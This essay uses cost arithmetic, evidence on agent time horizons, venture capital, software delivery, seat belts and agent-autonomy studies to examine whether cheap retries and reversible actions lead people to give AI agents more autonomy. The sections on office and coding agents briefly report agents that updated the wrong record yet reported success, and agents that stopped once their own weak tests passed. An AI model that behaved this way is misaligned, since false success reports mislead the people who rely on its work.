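# How cheap retries and reversible actions change willingness to delegate to AI agents

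## Retries, reversibility and the decision to delegate

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. People who use agents have to decide how much autonomy to give them, meaning the degree to which an agent acts without a person directing or approving each action. This can range from reading and approving every command to handing over a task in the evening and looking at the result in the morning. The choice depends heavily on how much damage or delay a failure would cause. For many tasks, both are now small because the agent can try again within minutes and someone can restore the files or records.

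An attempt is one run of an agent at a task, whether it succeeds or fails. When an attempt fails without lasting harm, its cost is the sum of the computing, the checking that exposed the failure, and the work of undoing whatever the agent changed. Whether lasting harm is possible depends on the actions the agent took along the way:

- A **reversible action** is one after which somebody can fully restore the earlier state. An edit to a file under version control (software that keeps every saved version) is an example, since one command brings the old text back.
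- A **compensable action** leaves a permanent mark, but somebody can make good its effects at a bounded cost. An agent that orders the wrong jacket from a shop that gives refunds has placed a real order, and the buyer recovers the money for the price of return postage.
- An **irreversible action** allows neither restoration nor affordable compensation. An email that the recipient has read is the everyday case. A second email can apologise, but the recipient still knows what the first one said.

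Whether an action is reversible depends as much on the circumstances as on the command. Deleting a folder is reversible only while a backup exists, and an email can be stopped while it is still in the outbox. Irreversible loss is the harm that remains after people have undone and compensated for everything they can.

Do people and organisations give agents more autonomy when failures have less serious consequences, and does the remaining risk then concentrate in rare failures that nobody can undo? Giving agents more autonomy for this reason would be risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made mistakes less serious. Finding out how people actually behave requires observation, but arithmetic can show what someone who only wanted to keep losses down would do, and where the risk would then lie.

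### The cost of trying until it works

Suppose an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and, whether or not it succeeds, causes an irreversible loss L with probability q. A person would do the same task for w. Suppose also that someone notices every failure and the agent tries again until it succeeds. The expected number of attempts, N, is then one plus the chance of having to start over times N again: N = 1 + (1 − p)N, so N = 1/p. Each attempt costs c plus an expected loss of qL, which makes the expected cost of a finished task

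(c + qL)/p.

Delegation pays when this is less than w, or in other words when p exceeds (c + qL)/w.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) covers the part without the loss. It divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success and compares the result with the cost of hiring a human expert. It prices answers to test questions, where a wrong answer harms nobody, so it does not need the loss term qL.

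Suppose a person would do a task for $100, and each attempt at it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an irreversible loss of $100,000. The expected irreversible loss is therefore $1 per attempt. The two right-hand columns are for an agent that succeeds half the time.

| Cost of an attempt (c) | Success rate needed | Irreversible share of expected cost | Cost per finished task | Of which irreversible loss |
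|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 21% | about 5% | $42 | $2 |
| $5 | 6% | about 17% | $12 | $2 |
| $1 | 2% | 50% | $4 | $2 |

When the cost of an attempt falls from $20 to $1, an agent that fails 97 times out of 100 becomes worth using. Irreversible loss then rises from a negligible share of the total cost to half of it.

Cheaper attempts do not change the irreversible loss on tasks a firm had already delegated. The loss stays at $2 in the last column because c does not appear in qL/p, and its share grows only because the other costs fall. The firm's total irreversible loss rises only if it delegates new tasks, runs more attempts per task or reviews less.

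The tasks that newly become worth delegating are those at which the agent usually fails, so they need the most attempts. A firm with 1,000 tasks a year and a 50% success rate makes about 2,000 attempts, and should expect the $100,000 loss once in 50 years. If it adds 1,000 tasks on which the agent succeeds 5% of the time, it makes another 20,000 attempts, and the expected interval between losses drops to about four and a half years. The firm is still better off on average, because each new task costs it $40 instead of $100, including $20 of expected irreversible loss. The concentration of risk in rare failures therefore doesn't prove that anyone has been careless.

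The least reliable estimate is q, the chance of a disaster on each attempt, because people learn c and p quickly from experience but learn hardly anything about q. Even if a firm has run 10,000 attempts without a disaster, q could be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, qL is $30, and the success rate needed with $1 attempts is 31% rather than 2%.

### Reviewing some actions and holding others back

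A review is a check of an agent's action, by a person or another program, before the action takes effect. In the example, reviewing every action isn't worth the cost. If each attempt is a single action and a review catches 80% of losses, it saves an average of $0.80 per action, which is less than almost any human review costs.

But some actions carry more irreversible risk than others. Suppose 1% of them carry all of it. Each of those actions then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss and an expected loss of $100, so the same review is worth $80. Reviewing only that 1%, at $5 per review, costs an average of five cents per attempt and cuts the expected irreversible loss from $1 to $0.20. The 1% figure is illustrative, and the gain depends on identifying the dangerous actions beforehand. If a filter has to flag 10% of actions to catch every dangerous one, the average review is worth only $8. If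 the filter misses half the dangerous actions, half the expected loss remains even with a perfect reviewer, and 60% remains with a reviewer who catches 80% of losses.

Economists have an older argument for treating irreversible steps differently, and it goes beyond catching errors. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered the development of natural areas. Someone who preserves a valley can still build on it later, but someone who builds on it and then learns that it was worth more wild cannot undo that choice. If better information is coming, preserving the valley has a value beyond its immediate benefits, called an option value, because it keeps the choice open.

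Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applied the same reasoning to firms, since most investment spending is irreversible and most of it can be delayed. The extra value of waiting can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that for reasonable parameter values a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost, whereas the ordinary rule is to invest as soon as the benefits exceed the cost. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty became the standard treatment.

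Suppose, for example, that an agent proposes to delete an old database, which would save $200 in storage. There is a 1% chance that somebody still needs the data, in which case the loss is $10,000. Deleting now has an expected value of $200 minus $100, or $100. If a month's delay costs $10 and is enough to find out whether anyone needs the data, waiting is worth 99% of $200, minus $10, or $188. Waiting is therefore better, even though deleting now would be better than never deleting. If the agent could instead move the database to a recycle bin and restore it on request, waiting would gain almost nothing.

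The condition p > (c + qL)/w only compares letting the agent act now with giving the task to a person. An irreversible step can also be held until someone knows more, so breaking even isn't enough to justify letting the agent act now. Waiting has no value, though, if nobody will learn anything during the delay.

### Save points

Retrying wastes more work when tasks are long, because a late mistake means redoing all the good work before it. A checkpoint limits this waste by saving a state the system can return to, and returning to it is called a rollback.

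If an agent's chance of success halves with every two hours of work, it finishes a two-hour task half the time, a four-hour task a quarter of the time and an eight-hour task one time in 16. Starting from scratch after each failure, it needs 16 attempts on average to finish the eight-hour task, or 128 hours of work if every attempt runs to the end before anyone finds the fault. Saving the state and checking the work every two hours reduces the average to 16 hours, because each of the four two-hour stretches takes two attempts on average, or four hours. Hourly checkpoints would reduce the total to about 11 hours but would require about 11 checks instead of eight.

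Part of the eightfold saving comes from finding faults sooner. Even if the agent stopped as soon as it went wrong, checkpoints would cut the total from about 43 hours to about 12.

Checkpoints also reduce irreversible losses, which cheaper computing cannot do. If every hour of work carries the same chance of an irreversible mistake, cutting 128 hours to 16 cuts the expected irreversible loss per finished task by a factor of eight. However, a rollback restores only what is in the saved state. Rolling back to hour four restores the files, but an email sent in hour five stays in the recipient's inbox, and the next attempt may well send it again.

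### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The halving rule comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used data from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, judged by the time the task takes a human. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough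 given the noise. Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive".

A constant failure rate turned out not to describe the curve well. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of getting through t hours is exp(−(t/s)^k). The scale s stretches the curve, and the failure rate stays constant over time if the shape k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for humans. Two weeks later Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate and accepted that agents become less likely to fail as they go. Results from later agents also suggest a falling rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's summary of the public frontier in early 2026 as a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a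 half. The 50% horizon is therefore about eight times the 80% horizon, compared with about three times under a constant rate, though the range around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 61 hours.

However, differences in difficulty between tasks can make an agent appear to grow steadier as it works, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate and some tasks are harder per hour than others. Successes among the longest tasks then come mostly from the easy ones, so the curve over all tasks flattens out. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

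Zhao gets around the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice in a row at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate rises as the work goes on, the longer task is harder. In METR's data, Zhao finds no model for which repeated runs show a falling rate. For all five frontier models in METR's older data release, runs from separate batches point to a rising rate. The results from the newer release are less clear. Three of five models show a rising rate, but none of ten does when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed with real people. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that simply continues, which nobody can check with these data. Zhao allows for another explanation, that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs for it.

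The constant rate is therefore best treated as a convenient middle case. In the checkpoint example, the shape parameter k changes the size of the gain from checkpoints but not its direction. If the chance of success on two hours of work stays at 50%, the eight-hour task takes about 39 hours without checkpoints when k is 0.6, and 2,048 hours when k is 1.5. With checkpoints it takes 16 hours in either case, provided that each stretch behaves like a fresh two-hour task.

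### Three weak assumptions

The retry formula treats attempts as independent, so Zhao's easy and hard tasks are a problem for it too. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent repeatedly tried tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 20 attempts at each of a set of office tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts overall, and in all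 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. If each attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only about three times in 10,000.

A failure is therefore evidence that the agent may not be able to do the task. If we use METR's thirds and assume the agent has a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its chance of success is 1 in 2 on the first attempt, 1 in 6 after one failure and 1 in 10 after two. With $1 attempts, the formula gives a cost of $4 per finished task. If the firm gives up after five attempts and pays a person $100, the true average is about $40. Delegating still saves money, but nearly two-thirds of attempts, each with $1 of irreversible risk, go to tasks the agent could never finish.

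The formula also holds only if someone notices every failure. I would not rely on that when the success rate is low, because no check is perfect.

Suppose the check lets through 5% of wrong results. If an agent succeeds half the time, about 5% of the accepted results are wrong. That share rises to 16% at a 21% success rate, and to 71% at 2%, the rate that cheap attempts seemed to make acceptable. It rises because an agent that fails more often produces more wrong results for the check to miss.

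In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how useful retries are on programming problems when tests can pass wrong solutions. They let models retry until a solution passed the tests, then counted a gain if it was correct and subtracted a penalty if it was wrong. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing, and it was zero for weak models when the penalty was high. The models are old, but better models do not remove the problem, because more retries cannot make a test stricter.

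In office work, an agent's failures can be hard to see. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records. In some, the agent had updated the wrong record and reported success. Such a change may be reversible in principle, but nobody will undo it until they notice the mistake, and the longer that takes, the more other work depends on it.

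Finally, the person who decides whether to delegate has to be the one who bears L. If a customer or an insurer pays instead, there is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. In the worked example, a firm that ignores L lowers the success rate it requires from 21% to 20% when an attempt costs $20, and from 2% to 1% when an attempt costs $1. In the $1 case, it will accept tasks that need twice as many attempts. The price of a $20 attempt restrains the firm almost regardless of who pays for the rare disaster. At $1, the expected loss is half of the expected cost per attempt, and it restrains the firm only if the firm expects to pay it.

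## Earlier technologies that made failure cheaper: cloud computing, software releases and car safety

The arithmetic suggests that when people have less to lose from an attempt, they will try more long shots and have less reason to check each attempt. Something close to this happened in venture capital after 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power and it became cheaper to test an idea for an online business. Software teams that can reverse a bad release within an hour and drivers who wear seat belts also have less to lose from a mistake than those before them. But not all of them responded as the investors did, and seat belts seem to have hardly changed how people drive.

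### Venture capital after cloud computing

Venture capitalists buy stakes in young firms, many of which fail. They usually pay in rounds, so they can use a small first payment to find out whether a firm is promising, and stop if it isn't. Before 2006, an online business had to buy its servers before anyone knew whether customers would come. Amazon's cloud services made it cheaper to find out whether a business would work, because founders could rent computing in small amounts and add more as demand grew. Running a large business didn't become cheaper, because renting costs more per unit than owning. Dropbox, a file-storage firm that started on Amazon's servers, moved to its own once it was big enough.

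Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, used the launch of Amazon's cloud services as a natural experiment, since founders and investors had not expected it. They collected data on the first early-stage funding rounds of 8,961 American startups between 2002 and 2010. Eight industries, including software, retail and travel, had many firms that did business online and could therefore benefit from the cloud. Another 19, such as biopharmaceuticals, semiconductors and medical devices, had little use for it and served as the comparison group. Subtracting the change in the comparison group from the change in the online industries removes the effect of any boom or slump that hit both equally.

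First rounds in the online industries shrank by 15% to 27% relative to the comparison group. Online startups that survived for three years had raised as much in total by then as those in the comparison group, as one would expect if only the early test had become cheaper. The number of startups getting their first funding rose from about 375 a year to over 700 in the online industries, and from about 350 to 450 in the comparison group. If the online industries had grown only as fast as the comparison group, they would have reached about 480, so more than 200 extra startups a year got their first funding.

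Ewens and colleagues explain the increase with a rule that has the same form as p > c/w, the condition for delegating a task that carries no irreversible risk. An investor pays X to fund a startup's first stage, and a startup that gets through is worth G. The investment is worthwhile if the chance of getting through exceeds X/G. In their example, a startup that gets through needs another $10 million and then has a 40% chance of selling for $100 million, so G is $40 million minus $10 million, or $30 million. If the first stage costs $4 million, the investor needs a 13% chance of getting through. If it costs $2 million, 7% is enough, so a startup with a 10% chance becomes worth funding.

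An investor who backs more startups also has less time for each. Venture capitalists usually oversee a startup by sitting on its board. The table shows how board seats, follow-on funding and failures changed in the online industries, relative to the comparison group, after allowing for differences between investors.

| Outcome | Average for all startups | Change, all investors | Change, investors active before 2006 |
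|---|---|---|---|
| An investor took a board seat in the first round | 14% | −3.0 points (not significant) | −5.3 points |
| The startup got follow-on funding | 57% | −1.9 points (not significant) | −5.2 points |
| The startup failed by the end of 2015 | 51% | +1.2 points (not significant) | +5.4 points |

The changes are statistically significant only for the 506 investors who had made at least three investments before 2006. But these are also the investors whose habits can be compared before and after, so careless newcomers cannot explain the result. Board seats fell by about a fifth for this group. That is a moderate loosening of oversight compared with the growth in the number of startups, which was almost 50% higher than it would have been if the online industries had grown only as fast as the rest.

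Ewens and colleagues think the extra failures came about because investors were mostly backing long shots, not worse firms. The founders were younger and less likely to have started a firm before, but the startups that reached a second round had gained 15% to 20% more in value since the first than similar firms in the comparison group. Startups that were merely weaker would not have gained more. Looser supervision may still have caused some of the failures, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of riskier choices.

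This is the closest there is to causal evidence that cheaper failure leads to more attempts and less oversight. The change came from outside the venture capital industry and affected some sectors much more than others, though both groups had followed similar trends beforehand. When the researchers moved the launch date by a year in either direction, the main results were no longer significant. The results held when they excluded 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital, and when they excluded firms that made mobile apps. Tests of this kind cannot fully rule out that something else changed for online businesses in the same years.

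Some of the oversight moved to accelerators, which put groups of startups through a short programme of mentoring. They first appeared in 2005 and then multiplied. Ewens and colleagues see them as a response to the reduced oversight from investors, since one programme can advise many inexperienced founders at low cost.

### Software teams that release often

Software releases that broke something for users used to do more damage. Gene Kim, a researcher who worked on early surveys of software teams, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that releases once involved hundreds of manual steps and were so disruptive that companies dared to make them only once a year. DORA, now part of Google Cloud, grew out of those surveys. In 2013 the surveys showed that teams could release several times a day, and that reliability seemed to require smaller and more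 frequent releases. A small change is easier to test, and reversing it loses less work.

DORA sorts its measures into two groups:

- **Throughput** covers how often a team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release.
- **Instability** covers the share of releases that need immediate repair, often by a rollback, and the share that the team had not planned and made only because of an incident.

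In the 2025 survey, 21% of respondents said they usually restored service within an hour of a failed change, and another 35% within a day. About 16% released on demand, several times a day. Failures were still common, and 38% of respondents said more than 16% of their changes caused problems that needed a fix.

Nearly 40% of respondents belonged to teams that combined above-average throughput with low instability, so DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. This doesn't show that releasing faster would make a team more stable, because well-run teams may simply be good at both. Kim attributes frequent, reliable releases to automated testing and monitoring, among other practices. Unlike a venture capitalist, who can sit on only a limited number of boards, a team with automated tests can check its hundredth release almost as easily as its first.

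AI has strained this arrangement. DORA estimated in 2024 that for every 25% increase in AI adoption, throughput fell by 1.5% and instability rose by 7.2%. In 2025, people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still reported more instability. Of the ten outcomes in the 2025 analysis, only individual effectiveness was more strongly linked to AI adoption than instability was. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget (2025) that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

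These are correlations in a survey of nearly 5,000 people describing their own work. DORA scored AI adoption by how much respondents relied on AI, trusted it and turned to it when they had a problem, and compared people with similar traits, environments and processes. It describes the results as comparisons, not causal effects. The survey is also weak evidence about autonomy. In mid-2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work, but 61% never used a mode that let it change code without direct oversight. Most of the instability therefore arose while people were directing the work, and a larger volume of changes may explain it better than a decision to stop checking.

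DORA tested whether instability does less harm where AI adoption is high and found no sign that it does. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This result does not support the argument, which some people make, that more failures hardly matter if a team can repair them quickly. Quick recovery may keep an outage short, but someone still has to drop other work to deal with it.

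DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls this cost an "instability tax". The report takes its data on the effects of AI from the 2025 survey and adds an example in which a firm goes from 50 releases a year to 56, while the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. If each failure means four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the yearly cost of failures rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million, a 34% increase when releases have grown by 12%. The failure rates are assumptions, and the calculation covers only failures that end after four hours, so it leaves out releases that do permanent damage, such as destroying customers' data.

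The volume of changes has kept growing since the survey. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, analysed more than 28 million automated build, test and release runs for CircleCI, which sells this service. Average throughput had risen by 59%, but almost all of the gain went to the top teams. At Spotify, AI more than doubled the number of code changes that engineers merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify responded by reviewing its quality controls and changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, which does not fit a simple account of growing carelessness.

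### Seat belts and risk compensation

The best-known argument that safety measures encourage risk comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). It examined the equipment that the US government began requiring in cars in the 1960s, such as seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the rules, projected it forward, and found that total deaths were about as high as the model predicted without the rules. Fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were dying, as we would expect if better-protected drivers take more risks.

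The finding depends on how well the model predicts what would have happened without the rules. Crandall and Graham (1984) used more years of data in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* and found some riskier driving but a clear net saving of lives.

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. He proposed that people have a level of risk they are willing to accept and adjust their behaviour to stay at it. For Peltzman, drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so riskier driving could cancel any share of a safety measure's benefit. In Wilde's theory it cancels all of the benefit, unless something changes how much risk people will accept. Yet US road deaths per person fell by more than half between the late 1960s and the early 2010s. Wilde's supporters can answer that people became willing to accept less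 risk, but without a separate measure of the risk people will accept, that answer would fit any result.

Seat belt laws allow a cleaner test because American states introduced them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used the laws to estimate how greater belt use affects traffic deaths. If belts made drivers reckless, deaths should have risen among people whom belts do not protect, such as pedestrians and cyclists. They found no significant rise in these deaths, and total deaths fell. Belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, more likely because the most dangerous drivers are the last to put on a belt than because belted drivers took more risks, which should also have raised pedestrian deaths.

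The evidence for risk compensation is stronger for antilock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that Munich taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and that drivers of the taxis with antilock brakes drove more aggressively. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes significantly reduced collisions or injuries among drivers in Washington State, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

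The best estimate is that riskier driving offset almost none of the benefit of seat belts, and the fall in total deaths rules out a full offset. With antilock brakes, it may have offset most or all of the benefit. James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) helps to explain the difference. Hedlund argued that people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and they are free to change it. Drivers soon forget about a seat belt, but they feel better brakes at every hard stop and can use them to arrive sooner.

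### From startups and cars to agents

The pressure on oversight in venture capital should also apply to AI agents, because it comes from a shortage of attention. An engineer who starts ten agents instead of one has no more time to check them. Even if nobody becomes less careful, each attempt will get less oversight unless the firm hires more reviewers or automates some of the checking. Software teams have relied heavily on automated checks, which work best for failures that a test can detect.

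The investors' tolerance of failure applies much less well to agents. An investor who puts $2 million into a startup can lose at most $2 million, however badly the founders behave. An agent's attempt may cost $1 in computing and destroy records worth $100,000. In the retry formula, the investor faces only c, while the firm that uses the agent also faces qL. Venture capitalists also make many small bets in the hope of a few enormous gains, whereas a finished office task is worth roughly what a person would have charged for it. Running thousands more attempts therefore adds chances of a large loss without adding any chance of a similar gain.

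A seat belt reduces the same risk that careless driving raises, the driver's risk of death, so a driver who becomes slightly less careful is still safer overall. A backup protects only the files it covers. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost a firm $100 a month, with $90 from damaged files and $10 from harm that nobody can undo. Backups that restore the files for free cut the loss to $10. If the firm then lets the agent do twice as much work on its own, the loss rises to $20. That is still far less than $100, but the firm's irreversible loss has doubled.

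The closest parallel on the road is the pedestrian, whom a driver's seat belt does not protect. Cohen and Einav's finding that pedestrians did not suffer is therefore mildly reassuring. But agents fit Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation better than seat belts do, because a developer knows the backup exists, saves time by skipping approvals, and can often turn them off in the settings. Undo tools could therefore plausibly lead developers to take more risks.

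## Coding agents: from approving each step to letting them run

If people take more risks when mistakes are easy to undo, programmers should be among the first to show it. Most use Git, a version-control system that stores a snapshot of a project whenever somebody commits a change, so they can easily restore a file that an agent has spoiled. Automated tests reveal many mistakes within minutes, before the code reaches users. And because code is text, a developer can give several agents their own copies and keep the best result.

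Developers usually make these copies with Git worktrees, which are separate working folders that share one stored history. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), four agents in separate worktrees finished an estimated 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as a single agent would have, based on the sum of their working times. However, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), worktrees separate only the code, so agents still share databases and external services unless somebody separates those too. Git also can't undo changes to those databases and services, since it restores only committed files.

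### What an attempt costs

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) measured the cost of having agents build whole programs or code libraries, and scored the results with tests the agents could not see. An attempt by a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $3.02 in computing for a library and $5.69 for a program. At the same computing prices, a program cost $1.77 with the newer GPT-6 Sol and $5.50 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

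An attempt at a substantial program therefore costs about $2 to $6 in computing, but rarely produces a finished program. The programs passed between 70% and 80% of the hidden tests on average, and on the hardest tasks almost no run came close to passing them all. The agents also tended to stop too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs on hard tasks and found that in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On one database tool, the agent's tests had never connected to a database, so they could not catch failures that occur only with a real connection.

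Git makes undoing an agent's failed attempt nearly free, but checking the agent's work is expensive. If a developer who costs $90 an hour spends 20 minutes checking the result, the check costs $30, five to fifteen times as much as the computing for the attempt. When attempts are this cheap, a developer who wants to save money or time has the most to gain from checking less.

Spending more on a single attempt gains little. Lyu and colleagues also let the main agent divide the work among subagents that it starts and directs. This raised scores by 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain on programs was 1.2 points for 3.2 times the price. Two runs of the same task with the same setup differed by about 7 points on average. Keeping the better of two separate attempts would therefore gain half of that, or about 3.5 points, for twice the price, but only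 if somebody can tell which attempt is better.

### How many agents people run at once

Running several agents at once is common among keen users but not yet among others. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the company's own staff at the 99th percentile of usage were regularly getting more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, enough to keep three agents busy for over 20 hours each.

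In *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, jellyfishresearch found more modest use of parallel agents among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over a 30-day period, 84% of users never had more than two agents running at once, and only 6.1% of active time involved several agents. By contrast, the 14 experienced users whom Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot* estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running agents in parallel, most often three at a time.

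*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports a higher figure for public projects, where 79% of the 33,596 pull requests (proposals to merge a change) from agents were open at the same time as another one from an agent. But a pull request can stay open for days while it waits for a person, so the agents may not have been working at the same time.

None of these figures measures how often people make several attempts at the same task. The developers at Microsoft mostly started a new task while waiting for an agent to finish another, and jellyfishresearch could not tell whether a user's sessions belonged to one project. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* describes giving one specification to three agents and comparing their results, but it is unclear how many teams do this.

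Attention is the main limit on parallel work. The developers at Microsoft missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. Long and colleagues then built a planning tool and dashboard and tested them with 16 developers. With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. Better displays may therefore let people start more work than they can correct.

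### Anthropic's study of autonomy

The most detailed evidence on how much freedom people give agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February. The company used two sources of data:

- **Claude Code sessions.** Anthropic could follow these from start to finish, so it could see how long the agent worked and when the user stepped in. They cover one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.
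- **Tool calls through the public API**, the interface that other firms use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Thousands of customers use the API for many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link their calls into sessions. It therefore took a random sample of 998,481 calls and judged each one separately.

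The table shows what changed in Claude Code. The first two rows compare users with different amounts of experience, and the other two compare different months.

| Measure | Lower experience or earlier date | Higher experience or later date |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action ran without approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |
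| Length of the longest turns | under 25 minutes (October 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The third row gives the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer. The typical turn stayed around 45 seconds throughout, so the growth came from a small number of ambitious uses. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

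Experienced users approve less and interrupt more, which Anthropic suggests reflects a change in their method of oversight. New users approve each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

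Overseeing an agent by interrupting it works well only if the developer can undo what the agent did before the interruption.

In the API sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Humans appeared to take some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% on highly complex ones.

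If the 0.8% share of irreversible actions applied independently to each tool call, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But these actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, since an agent that answers customers may send emails all day while an agent that edits code sends none. Most irreversible actions also do no harm. For example, most of those emails are ones the customer needed.

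These percentages are rough. Claude labelled the calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data. A check against internal data showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Claude also labelled each call separately, so it sometimes lacked the context to tell whether a backup made a deletion reversible. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades went through, and believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests.

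The sample also gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and much of it consists of repeated edits that Git can reverse. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher in work such as sales or customer service.

People have kept delegating larger pieces of work since then. Johnston and colleagues estimate a nearly tenfold rise in the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A later Anthropic study of seven months of Claude Code use found a shift towards end-to-end work, including deploying and running code. Deployed code can affect customers and live data, which Git does not protect.

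### Did reversibility cause the rise?

The Claude Code figures fit the idea that people delegate more when they can easily retry or undo an agent's work, but they cannot confirm it. Users may have come to trust the agent because it kept doing good work. The models also improved, although Anthropic points out that if capability were the only cause, one would expect the longest turns to jump with each new model, and they grew smoothly instead. Product defaults also played a part. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting, so new users started out giving it little autonomy, whatever they preferred.

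There may also be a selection effect. The data cover people who signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user. These users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run.

Git alone does not explain the pattern well, because users had it from their first session. It could explain a change that came with experience only if users needed time to learn that they could rely on it. A proper test would compare developers who can undo an agent's work with similar developers who cannot, and Anthropic's study has no such comparison.

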